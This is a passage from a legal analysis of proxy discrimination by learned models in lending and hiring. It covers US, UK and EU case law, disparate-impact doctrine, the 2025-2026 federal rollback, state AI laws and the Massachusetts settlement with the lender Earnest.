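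People who have no other evidence of purpose must therefore show a close fit between the proxy and the protected trait. In the Ninth Circuit's *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2020), two people with hearing disabilities sued an insurer that covered cochlear implants but no other treatment for hearing loss. The exclusion did not match disability exactly, because it affected people whose hearing loss was too mild to be a disability and spared disabled people who needed only an implant. The complaint failed because it did not indicate how many people were in each group. The court let the plaintiffs try again and acknowledged that only the insurer might have the figures. Someone refused by a model usually lacks such figures too.

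The Fourth Circuit took a stricter approach in *Anderson v. Crouch* (2026), upholding West Virginia's refusal to cover gender-transition surgery under its public health insurance. It held that judges may presume discriminatory intent only when a law overwhelmingly affects a protected group and has no logical purpose except to target that group. The case concerned a state policy, so other courts may not apply the same test to a private company.

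In the lending example, 75% of the applicants from the listed schools belong to the protected group. That is a closer fit than in *Feeney*, where women were about 61% of the people the preference disadvantaged, but much looser than the fit between grey hair and age. The schools also predict default within each group, which gives the lender a logical reason to consider them. The combination of city and home ownership, however, identified every member of the protected group and nobody else. It predicted default only for that reason, so it could meet even the Fourth Circuit's test for proxy discrimination.

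It is less clear what a close fit proves. If using such a combination is the same as using the trait, as the footnote in *Pac. Shores* suggests, then motive should not matter, just as it does not when a written rule names the trait. But the Seventh Circuit was worried about employers who "evade" the law, and the Fourth Circuit speaks of presuming intent. On their approach, close fit is evidence of a person's state of mind, and a lender could rebut it by showing that a training program had found the combination and that nobody had looked at it. The judges did not have to choose between these readings, because people had chosen every criterion at issue in these cases.

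### Four versions of the lender's model

Suppose four versions of the lender's model differ only in what people at the lender did. In each version, as before, attending a listed school adds 6.5 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk of default. Of these, 4 points reflect the school itself and 2.5 arise because attending a listed school is correlated with race.

In the first version, the credit manager wants fewer Black borrowers and tells the data team to include applicants' schools because he expects the model to use them against Black applicants. His intent is clear, and it makes no difference that a training program chose the weight, that the school helps predict default or that a quarter of the applicants hurt are not Black. Even a manager who merely believes that Black applicants are worse risks, and uses schools to act on that belief, is doing what the Court described in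 *Hazen Paper*.

In the second version, the lender finds the proxy in a test and keeps it. Intent is arguable and depends largely on what the test showed. Suppose it showed only that the school term lowers approval rates for Black applicants, and the lender kept the term because it improves predictions. The word "reaffirmed" in *Feeney* lets a court examine this later decision as well as the original one, but the lender seems to have kept the term in spite of the effect. Its explanation is much less convincing if dropping the term would barely have worsened the predictions.

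Suppose the lender refits the model with race included and learns from the drop in the weight, from 6.5 points to 4, that the other 2.5 points help only because they stand in for race. If it keeps those points because they help, it is knowingly using race to predict default. The lender could reply that it wanted accuracy and did not care where it came from, but the pension plan in *Manhart* was unlawful even though its predictions were accurate. The applicant has the better argument, but its support from *Manhart* is limited because that plan named sex openly, and extending the ruling to a hidden proxy would go further than any of these decisions.

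In the third version, the lender never tests the model, although careful testing would have found the proxy. The lender is careless but does not intend to discriminate.

In the fourth version, the lender runs every test available, but its estimates of race, based on surnames and addresses, are too rough to reveal the pattern. The lender doesn't intend to discriminate here either. If a researcher with better data later tells the lender about the proxy and the lender keeps using it, the lender is in the same position as if it had found the proxy through its own testing.

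In credit cases, these differences may determine whether an applicant has any federal claim, because the CFPB's 2026 rule covers only intentional proxies. The rule clearly covers the manager who wanted fewer Black borrowers and excludes the lender that never tested.

### What Mobley could not allege

Mobley's claim that Workday intentionally discriminated failed because he alleged only that the company knew its tools had a discriminatory effect, not that it intended that effect. In her July 2024 order, Judge Lin found he had plausibly alleged that he was qualified for the jobs, that Workday's tools had a disparate impact, and that the tools could detect his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his 1995 graduation.

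Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects. Judge Lin cited an appeals ruling against an Uber driver, issued less than three weeks earlier, which repeated that mere awareness of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough to prove intentional discrimination. She dismissed the intentional race and age claims without permission to amend them, but Mobley may ask to restore them if the evidence Workday has to hand over reveals an intention to discriminate. An email explaining why the company kept a feature after a bad test result might reveal that intention, but the test result alone probably would not.

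Lin did not consider whether a Morehouse degree fits race closely enough to count as race itself. A rule against Morehouse graduates would hurt almost only Black men, but it would leave nearly all Black applicants unaffected. British and European lawyers have argued about criteria like this for much longer.

### A swimming pool and some electricity meters

In 1985 Peter James and his wife, both 61, went to a council swimming pool in Eastleigh, in southern England. She got in free and he paid 75p, because the council gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men.

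In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the council had waived a charge for people who had reached the state pension age. It wanted to help people who had stopped earning, and the Court of Appeal thought this purpose kept the rule from being direct discrimination. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that James would not have had to pay if he had been a woman. Because the law set different pension ages for men and women, any rule that used the pension age also distinguished between them, whatever its purpose.

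Using a criterion that correlates with a protected characteristic is not always direct discrimination. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered a bakery's refusal to make a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage". The customer was gay, but people of any sexual orientation may support gay marriage, and the bakers would have refused the same order from any of them. The court held that the slogan was not close enough to sexual orientation to be a proxy for it.

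The Court of Justice of the European Union has been more willing to consider whether an inexact proxy conceals discrimination. CHEZ, an electricity company, placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said that people in the district tampered with their meters. A local shopkeeper, who was not Roma, complained that she couldn't read hers.

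In 2015 the court ruled that this would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether that was so, but pointed to several pieces of evidence. CHEZ used the high meters only in Roma districts. It had told Bulgaria's equality commission that Roma people did most of the tampering, but called this common knowledge instead of documenting it. It also applied the practice to every household, whether or not anyone there had touched a meter, and still did so almost 25 years after starting.

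The word "maintained" helps claimants as much as "reaffirmed" does in America, because it covers a company that discovers a proxy and keeps using it. But the evidence in the CHEZ case concerned what people at the company believed. A model trained on tampering records could learn to penalise the same district without anyone holding such beliefs, and the ruling does not settle whether the reasons for the penalty would then relate to ethnic origin.

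### Can a learned proxy be direct discrimination?

In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that using a proxy can count as direct discrimination. Most scholars had treated biased models as indirect discrimination. The difference matters because a company usually cannot justify direct discrimination.

Amazon's abandoned CV-ranking model, which reportedly marked down graduates of two women's colleges, is one of the clearest examples. Such a criterion disadvantages only women, and it doesn't matter that most women studied elsewhere. The swimming pool's rule likewise affected only some men, those aged 60 to 64. If a recruiter had written "deduct points for women's colleges", a British tribunal would have had little trouble finding direct discrimination without examining the recruiter's motives. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors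 see no reason for a different result when a model learned the rule in training.

One objection is that this argument covers very few models, because most learned proxies resemble the listed schools, which also count against people outside the protected group. The applicant could say that if she had been white, she would probably have gone to another school and got the loan. If that were enough to show direct discrimination, almost any indirect discrimination would become direct, and companies would lose the right to justify it. The argument therefore has to be limited to proxies that are exact, or very nearly so.

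Another objection is that a lender that has never examined its model's weights has not adopted any particular reason for refusing people, whereas Eastleigh council knew what its rule said. This is not very persuasive for an exact proxy. The lender chose to act on the model's output, and if ignorance protected it, a company could avoid liability for direct discrimination simply by not examining its model. The objection is much more persuasive for inexact proxies, because the court in CHEZ, which concerned such a proxy, looked for the company's reasons.

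The lack of a defence is a harder objection to answer. A company could be liable for a proxy that nobody could have found, and could not argue that the proxy served a useful purpose. European law already accepts something like this for written criteria. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices on the basis of accurate statistics. But those insurers knew they were pricing by sex and could stop.

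The argument is convincing for criteria such as women's colleges but weak for the listed schools. It relies on cases about criteria that people chose, so a court could confine those cases to their facts. The table applies the argument to the four versions of the model and adds an exact proxy for comparison.

| What the lender did | Intent in American law | Direct discrimination: listed schools | Direct discrimination: an exact proxy |
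|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the proxy on purpose | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Found it in testing and kept it | Arguable | Arguable, if the lender kept it for reasons relating to race | Strongly arguable |
| Did not test, though testing would have found it | Absent | Probably absent | Arguable, since ignorance is no defence |
| Could not have found it | Absent | Probably absent | Arguable, but the harshest case |

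### Whether it is safer not to test

A cautious lawyer might advise the lender not to test or change the model. If a test finds a proxy, the lender then knows about it, and the applicant's lawyers may obtain the written results unless privilege protects them. Fixing the problem can also be risky. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

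The advice is weaker than it sounds. In *Ricci*, the employer cancelled results that candidates had already relied on, and the Court said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races before anyone takes it. Testing a model before launch is much closer to designing a fair test than to cancelling results. The lawyer also overestimates how much knowledge adds to a claim of intent, since Mobley's claim failed even though he alleged that Workday knew. A bad test result does more damage in a negligence case, where the main question is often what the company knew.

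Refusing to test also carries risks. American courts often treat someone who deliberately avoids confirming a strong suspicion as if he had known the truth. In a disparate treatment claim, this establishes only knowledge, and the applicant must still prove purpose. The refusal may help her do so, because the court in *Pac. Shores* listed departures from the defendant's normal procedures as one kind of evidence. If a lender checks every model for accuracy, fraud and stability, but cancels the race test after an alarming preliminary result, a jury may reasonably question its reasons for cancelling.

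Some rules also require less than purpose. Under the statute that bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, the Ninth Circuit allows damages for "deliberate indifference" as well as for hostility, and it noted that Congress thought such discrimination came mostly from thoughtlessness. An insurer that ignored repeated warnings about its model might be liable under that standard. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Hazen Paper* that recklessness can also double the damages in an age case, but only if the employee first proves that age motivated the decision.

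British public bodies can break the law by failing to check whether their software is biased. South Wales Police used facial recognition software to look for wanted people in crowds in Cardiff. The manufacturer withheld its training data as commercially confidential, and the police never established by other means whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that they had breached their duty to consider equality, even though nobody had proved that the software was biased. That duty binds public authorities and others who carry out public functions, but the Equality Act places no equivalent duty on a private lender.

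## Liability for unequal effects, and the split between governments that keep it and those that drop it

An intent standard easily covers a written age limit, but it clearly covered only one of the lender's four versions. Disparate-impact law can cover the others, but a claimant needs substantial evidence, and a company can defeat her claim at several points. Since 2025 the U.S. federal government has been trying to abandon disparate-impact liability, while several states have written it into their own rules.

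### A screening model on trial

Suppose an insurance company uses a learned model to decide which applicants for a claims handler job to interview. The vendor trained the model on the records of past employees to predict whether a person would still be there with a satisfactory rating after a year. This year 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied. The company interviewed everyone who scored above its cut-off: 300 men and 210 women.

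The rejected women first have to identify the practice they are challenging. They would probably name the score and the cut-off together, since neither rejects anybody alone. They might prefer to challenge something narrower, such as a penalty for gaps in a work history, but may be unable to isolate it. Under Title VII, a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That rule suits a neural network rather well, though a company that can switch off individual inputs may find it hard to argue that its process is inseparable, or that the women should have been more specific.

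In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test along the way. Even if the company's recruiters went on to hire equal numbers of men and women, the women whom the model screened out would still have a claim.

Next comes the disparity. The model advanced 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's, below the four-fifths guideline. To see whether chance could explain this, a statistician starts from the overall rate of 25.5% and asks how large a gap random variation would normally produce:

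z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √[0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)] = 0.09 / 0.0195 ≈ 4.6

The gap between men's and women's interview rates is 4.6 standard deviations. If men and women had the same chance of an interview, a gap this large would occur about four times in a million. Courts have often accepted two or three standard deviations as enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

The ratio measures the size of the gap, and z measures how unlikely a gap that large would be by chance. If the model had accepted 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio would still be 0.70 but z would be only 1.5. With 100,000 of each and acceptance rates of 30% and 29.4%, z would be 2.9, even though the ratio would be 0.98 and few people would call that a substantial disparity. The ratio also depends on whether one compares acceptances or rejections. The model rejected 79% of the women and 70% of the men,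 so a woman was only 13% more likely to be rejected, which sounds much milder than 30% less likely to be accepted.

Neither figure shows that the model caused the gap. Suppose the company had actually been filling two jobs, with these results:

| Job | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 240 of 600 | 96 of 240 | 40% |
| Fraud investigator | 60 of 400 | 114 of 760 | 15% |
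| Total | 300 of 1,000 | 210 of 1,000 | |

The totals, the ratio and z are all the same. But within each job the model advanced men and women at exactly the same rate, and the gap exists because more women applied for the job that was harder to get.

When there is only one job, the company can't use that explanation. It could still say that more of the men had the basic qualifications, and if so, the women should compare qualified men with qualified women. The argument might stop there with a human recruiter, but an expert can rerun a model. Suppose the women's expert removes the data on employment gaps, retrains the model on the same data otherwise, and moves the cut-off so that it still selects 510 people. It now selects 275 men and 235 women, and the difference in selection rates falls from 9 points to 4. The penalty for employment gaps therefore accounts for more than half of the original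 difference. The true share may be higher, because retraining can shift some of the penalty onto other inputs, such as the number of past employers.

This causal question differs from the one that decided the CoreLogic case, which was whether the vendor or the landlord had caused the refusal.

### Justifying the model

The company now has to show that its model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Duke Power failed to show this for its requirement of a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. The Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

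A learned model usually does better at this stage than a diploma rule, because its developer chose it for how well it predicts something the company cares about. If 30% of all applicants would have been good at the job, compared with 70% of the people the model selects, the model is useful. The women could still challenge the training target, since a model trained on managers' ratings copies any prejudice in those ratings. The 30% is also an estimate, because the company knows only how the people it hired turned out.

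Evidence that the whole model is useful doesn't show that the employment-gap input is useful. That difficulty leads to the last stage, where the women may win by proposing a better alternative.

### Two models with the same accuracy

An applicant who challenges a height requirement has to think of an alternative, such as step stools. If the challenge is to a learned model, the alternative can be another model, and a computer can produce hundreds. Changing the inputs, the training target or even the random numbers used to start training often gives a model that is about as accurate overall but wrong about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

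Suppose one could know how every applicant would have performed. The two versions of the insurer's model might then compare as follows.

| | Original model | Model without employment gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by both | 255 men, 195 women; 324 good at the job | The same people |
| Selected by this model only | 45 men, 15 women; 33 good at the job | 20 men, 40 women; 33 good at the job |
| All selected | 300 men, 210 women | 275 men, 235 women |
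| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Good at the job | 357 of 510 (70%) | 357 of 510 (70%) |

Both models select the same 450 people, and each selects 60 others. Those 60 are borderline, so each model is right about only slightly more than half of them. The insurer loses nothing by switching, and 25 more women get an interview. The women's rate now passes the four-fifths guideline, but z is still about 2.1, so the remaining gap is probably not due to chance either.

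Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that less discriminatory alternatives are common enough that the law should require companies to look for them before using a model. Under Title VII, a claim based on such an alternative requires that the employer "refuse" it, which is hard to show if nobody has offered one. A company can therefore leave the search to its opponents, who usually lack access to its data.

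Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun offered a way to settle the question for linear models in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024). Their method either finds a linear model with a smaller disparity that still meets the lender's performance requirements, or proves that none exists. On consumer-finance datasets, they found models with disparities that the lender could have avoided. The proof is useful to a lender and its critics, but it doesn't rule out a better nonlinear model.

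Changing what a program predicts can reduce unequal effects more than changing its inputs. The study of the health-care program that predicted costs also tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs. Under the original program, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new version cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), found mathematical and computational obstacles to searching efficiently for a less discriminatory model, but thought these were weak in practice. They worried more about comparing models without fresh data. If the women's expert tries 500 models on the same 2,000 applicants and presents the one with the smallest gap, some of the improvement is luck and will disappear with next year's applicants.

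The accuracy figures are also uncertain. If the alternative had found 347 good employees instead of 357, the whole difference would come from its borderline picks, of whom 23 out of 60 would be good instead of 33. In samples that small, the difference could be chance (z is about 1.8). The original model also rejected those 60 people, so the company has no record of how they would have performed. It could interview and hire some applicants just below the cut-off to find out, but few companies do that voluntarily. Much therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof.

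### How Washington dropped the effects test

The federal retreat began with *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an executive order that President Trump issued on April 23, 2025. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, review pending ones within 45 days, and review existing consent judgments within 90. He also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability. The order could not repeal a statute or take away anyone's right to sue.

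By September 30, 2025, the EEOC had stopped investigating charges that rested only on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The CFPB went further in its April 2026 rule on credit. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the agency had already stopped using the theory in its supervision and enforcement. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, mostly from individuals, and finalised it without changes.

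The CFPB's legal argument rests on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed impact claims under particular statutes on employment, age and housing, and it looks for language about effects when deciding whether a statute permits them. The Act has no such language. The old regulation relied instead on what members of Congress wrote while passing the 1976 version of the Act, and the CFPB acknowledges that this history supports the other side. A Senate report cited *Griggs* and said courts were free to look at effects. A judge who cares mainly about text could well agree with the agency, but the Supreme Court has never decided the point. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* stresses that courts, Congress and regulators had accepted for fifty years that the Act allows impact claims.

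On May 27, 2026, four organisations sued to block the rule, as National Mortgage Professional's *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB's ECOA Overhaul* (2026) reported. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that test lenders' models for discrimination. The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that the agency exceeded its authority and that its acting director had no right to lead it.

### The Justice Department's version of Title VII

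The most ambitious federal document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote for the EEOC on June 9. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. It left Title VII's impact provisions in place but reinterpreted them as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, so that unequal results create liability only when they indicate that intentional discrimination is likely.

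This would change the claims handlers' case at every stage. The women's complaint would have to set out facts showing that the model caused the disparity, before they could demand the company's data. The company would need to show only that the model is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose, and a court would presume that an ordinary selection procedure is job-related. Any alternative would have to be equally effective, including on cost, and if its effectiveness were "reasonably debatable", the company would win.

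The model that finds 357 good employees might meet even that standard, but the model that finds 347 would almost certainly fail. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks is a reason to suspect discrimination. So the government's position differs least from the traditional one where an alternative has no drawbacks, and learned models make such alternatives easier to find.

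But the opinion also treats a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if someone makes it in order to alter the racial balance. If the same reasoning applied to sex, the insurer would invite suspicion by refusing the alternative model, but would discriminate against men by adopting it in order to interview more women. The opinion does not explain how an employer could safely accept an alternative whose only advantage is a smaller disparity. Choosing between the models before launch might help, since the Supreme Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider fairness when it designs a test, but the opinion's language about motive is broad enough to cover that choice too.

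*Griggs* is the other difficulty for the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. The Supreme Court held Duke Power liable despite a finding that nobody had intended to discriminate, and in 1991 Congress put the impact test into Title VII. The Office replies that the finding was dubious, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on those facts. The government's better authority is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a results test in the Voting Rights Act as covering only results that strongly suggest intent. If the Court takes the same approach to employment, the Office's opinion will seem to have anticipated it.

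Until then, it binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* warns that it cannot protect employers from private or state cases. It expressly does not address age discrimination, so it doesn't affect the age claim in *Mobley*.

### Who can still bring a claim

A rejected job applicant can still sue over race or sex under Title VII. Whether older applicants can bring impact claims over age depends on where they sue. Judge Lin allowed such claims in *Mobley*, but the full federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the age statute lets only existing employees bring them (HR Dive, 2026).

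The change in the credit rule matters most to borrowers where the Fair Housing Act does not apply, such as credit cards, personal loans, ordinary car finance and some small-business lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A borrower refused a personal loan could still ask a judge to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act differently from the CFPB, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But she would have to win that argument before anyone examined the lender's model.

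The loss of federal investigators may do more harm than the change in doctrine. A woman the insurer rejected knows only about her own rejection. The figures of 300 and 210 are in the company's files, and she has to persuade a judge to let her see them. The EEOC could demand such records before it sued.

State attorneys general can also investigate, using both their own statutes and some federal ones, according to *Disparate Impact Lives* (Gray, Hall and colleagues, 2025). Massachusetts relied on both in its settlement over student loans. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that fourteen attorneys general issued joint guidance in September 2026 stating that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable.

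The federal government has pushed back against the states through funding. In March 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued the federal housing department, alleging that it threatened to cut off money for state and local agencies that enforce protections beyond those in the federal Act (National Law Review, *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*, 2026).

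### Five states, five different duties

State laws on automated decisions differ a great deal in what a rejected applicant would have to prove, though they are often listed together as if they regulated the same thing.

| State | What the law adds | Who can enforce it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Bans AI that someone develops or deploys with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
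| Illinois | Bans AI in employment that has a discriminatory effect, and ZIP codes as a proxy | State agency and individuals | January 1, 2026 |
| California | Applies employment discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated systems | State agency and individuals | October 1, 2025 |
| New Jersey | Sets out disparate-impact rules for employment, housing, credit and other fields | State agency and individuals | December 15, 2025 |
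| Colorado | Requires notice, an explanation and a chance of human review | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |

Texas comes closest to the new federal policy. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act provides that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent to discriminate. The law would cover a company that told its developers to screen out women, but not the insurer whose model learned to penalise employment gaps. A company that discovers a violation through its own tests can use this as a defence. The intent standard applies only to this Act. Texas's older employment statute still allows disparate-impact claims, so a woman the insurer rejected in Dallas might have a claim under that statute.

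Illinois, by contrast, amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI that has "the effect" of discriminating, whatever the employer meant. The amendment's clause on ZIP codes bans them only when they are used "as a proxy" for a protected trait. If "as a proxy" refers to someone's purpose, the clause adds little to the ban on intentional discrimination. If it refers to what the ZIP code does inside the model, a court will have to decide how much of the ZIP code's weight may come from its correlation with race. An employer can also avoid the clause by deleting ZIP codes and keeping the length of each applicant's commute, so the effects clause is more useful.

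California's employment rules define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait. They also make an employer's testing relevant to a discrimination claim, including how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about it. This weakens the argument against testing, since an employer that hasn't tested has no such evidence to show the court. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. From January 1, 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions.

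New Jersey's rules are broader because they cover lending and housing as well as jobs. A borrower there can bring a disparate impact claim under state law, much like the one the CFPB has removed from its regulation. New York also recently wrote disparate impact into state law, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

Colorado has changed course most sharply. Its 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the term was unconstitutionally vague, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC criticises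 the loss of the risk-management programmes that the earlier law required (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, imposes neither an intent test nor an effects test of its own. A company that rejects someone with substantial help from an automated system must describe the system's role within 30 days. If the person asks, the company must also name the product, its version and its developer, and list the kinds of personal data it used. The person can also ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by someone who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply follow the software. These duties create no new right to sue, but they would help the person with the first stage of a disparate-impact case under Colorado's existing discrimination law, because the person would know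 which product to challenge.

The Colorado statute also requires courts in state-law discrimination cases to divide responsibility between the vendor and the customer according to fault. The vendor is liable only if the customer used the system as the vendor intended or advertised, and the system materially influenced the decision. The statute also voids most contract terms that would shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. Under these rules, a vendor whose score led a landlord to refuse an applicant would not automatically escape liability just because the landlord made the final decision.

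### The objection about balancing

The best argument for dropping the effects test is that it can lead employers to adjust their results before anybody sues. Nearly every selection method favours some group, and an employer often can't tell in advance whether a court will accept its reasons. Proving that a test is valid can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items of documentation for one common kind of validation study under the EEOC's guidelines. Adjusting the results until the ratio looks safe may be cheaper. Justice Antonin Scalia made this objection in *Ricci*, writing that the law puts "a racial thumb on the scales".

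The insurer could reach 0.80 by interviewing another 30 women, for a total of 240. If it picked them at random from those the model had rejected, only about five would be good at the job, assuming that rejected men and women are equally likely to be good at it. Choosing them because of their sex would also be disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex, but a company could get a similar result less openly by trying different inputs until the ratio reached 0.80. A four-fifths guideline tempts companies to do this because they can improve the ratio without improving the model.

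Supporters of the effects test answer that the law does not require equal results. Trump's order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, which is hard to reconcile with a doctrine that lets a company win by justifying its practice. *Trump's Executive Order*, a response from the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses him of fundamentally misunderstanding the law. It is right on this point, because the insurer could lawfully keep its original model, despite the gap, if the model were justified and nobody could find a better one.

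The supporters' strongest case is the employment-gap penalty. Because of it, 25 women miss out on an interview, and the company gains nothing. Under an intent-only rule, these women have no claim unless somebody wanted that result, and with a learned model, probably nobody did. The insurer would also have no legal reason to look for the alternative.

Critics could reply that switching models would take interviews away from 25 men, and that the company would be switching because they are men. That complaint would be serious if the company had already invited them, as the New Haven firefighters' case shows, but it is much weaker before then. Each model applies the same formula to everyone without using their sex, and no applicant has a right to the borderline mistakes that one training run happened to produce.

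The balancing objection is therefore stronger against numerical targets than against a rule that makes challengers produce an equally good model. It regains some force when the alternative is slightly worse. If the second model really found only 347 good employees, the insurer would lose ten good employees so that 25 more women got an interview. The Justice Department would let the insurer refuse that exchange even if it were debatable whether the second model was less accurate. Someone who thinks women have already been disadvantaged once by those employment gaps might want the insurer to prove the loss before refusing.

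## Consumer protection: liability without proof of intent

A state can also challenge an automated decision under consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Massachusetts did this in July 2025, when it settled with Earnest Operations, a student lender. At various times, Earnest had used a scorecard, written rules, employees' personal judgement and a model that imitated earlier decisions.

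The Massachusetts Consumer Protection Act, Chapter 93A, bans unfair and deceptive practices in trade. After investigating Earnest, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accepted an assurance of discontinuance, a written agreement that the state files in court instead of suing. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to change how it lends. In the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the company denied the allegations and any violation of law, and no judge has ruled on the allegations.

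### One lender, four kinds of criterion

Earnest's automated process generally had three stages. Written rules could refuse an applicant at the first two, and a scoring model recommended whether to lend and at what interest rate.

For loans that refinanced student debt, Earnest began with a scorecard whose variables and weights people chose because they thought these would predict default. Until September 13, 2017, one variable was the cohort default rate, the U.S. Department of Education's measure of how often each college's borrowers default. Suppose two engineers have the same salary and debts, but 3% of borrowers from one engineer's college default and 12% from the other's. The second engineer gets a lower score because more borrowers from her college defaulted.

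The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, which it called a disparate impact under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A Massachusetts regulation treats a breach of federal consumer credit law as a breach of Chapter 93A, so the state could enforce the federal Act through its own statute. The state separately alleged that using the variable was unfair and deceptive.

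Until June 30, 2023, a written rule at Earnest automatically refused any applicant who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident with a green card. The rule applied before the applicant had submitted a full application, so nobody had assessed whether they could repay. Immigration status isn't a protected trait under the federal Act, and Regulation B lets a lender consider it when assessing whether it could collect the debt. The state therefore alleged that the rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. A disparate-impact claim normally has to show an actual disparity first, not just a risk of one. Earnest might have answered that a borrower whose visa expires may leave the country and be hard to sue, but that would better justify a rule about how long a visa lasts than a refusal of every noncitizen without a green card.

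Employees could also overrule the model. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 ordinary underwriters granted them at their own discretion. The underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no instructions on how to weigh them. They could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, for example, even if the model's score would have meant a higher rate. Earnest had no set way to record the reasons for these exceptions.

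Here the state alleged only that the overrides were unfair or deceptive, not that they breached the federal Act. It based this claim partly on the fact that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results. The claim doesn't require a protected group. Massachusetts courts could accept it because they consider, among other things, whether a practice offends established ideas of fairness. A lender could reasonably reply that discretion helps it find good borrowers whom a formula misses, but that defence is difficult without a record of why it granted exceptions.

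Earnest began making new student loans in 2019. According to the state, Earnest designed the model for these loans, at least in part, to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have kept penalising applicants from the same colleges even without the default rate as an input, just as a model trained on prejudiced loan officers' decisions copies their prejudice. The state did not allege that the new model had produced unequal results.

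| Part of the process | Where the criterion came from | The state's legal theory |
|---|---|---|
| College default rate, until September 2017 | A scorecard | Disparate impact under the federal Act; also unfair and deceptive |
| Refusals without a green card, until June 2023 | A written rule | Risk of unequal outcomes by national origin under the federal Act; also unfair and deceptive |
| Overrides, until 2018 | Individual underwriters | Unfair or deceptive |
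| Model for new student loans, from 2019 | Earlier decisions | Failure to take reasonable precautions, as an unfair or deceptive practice |

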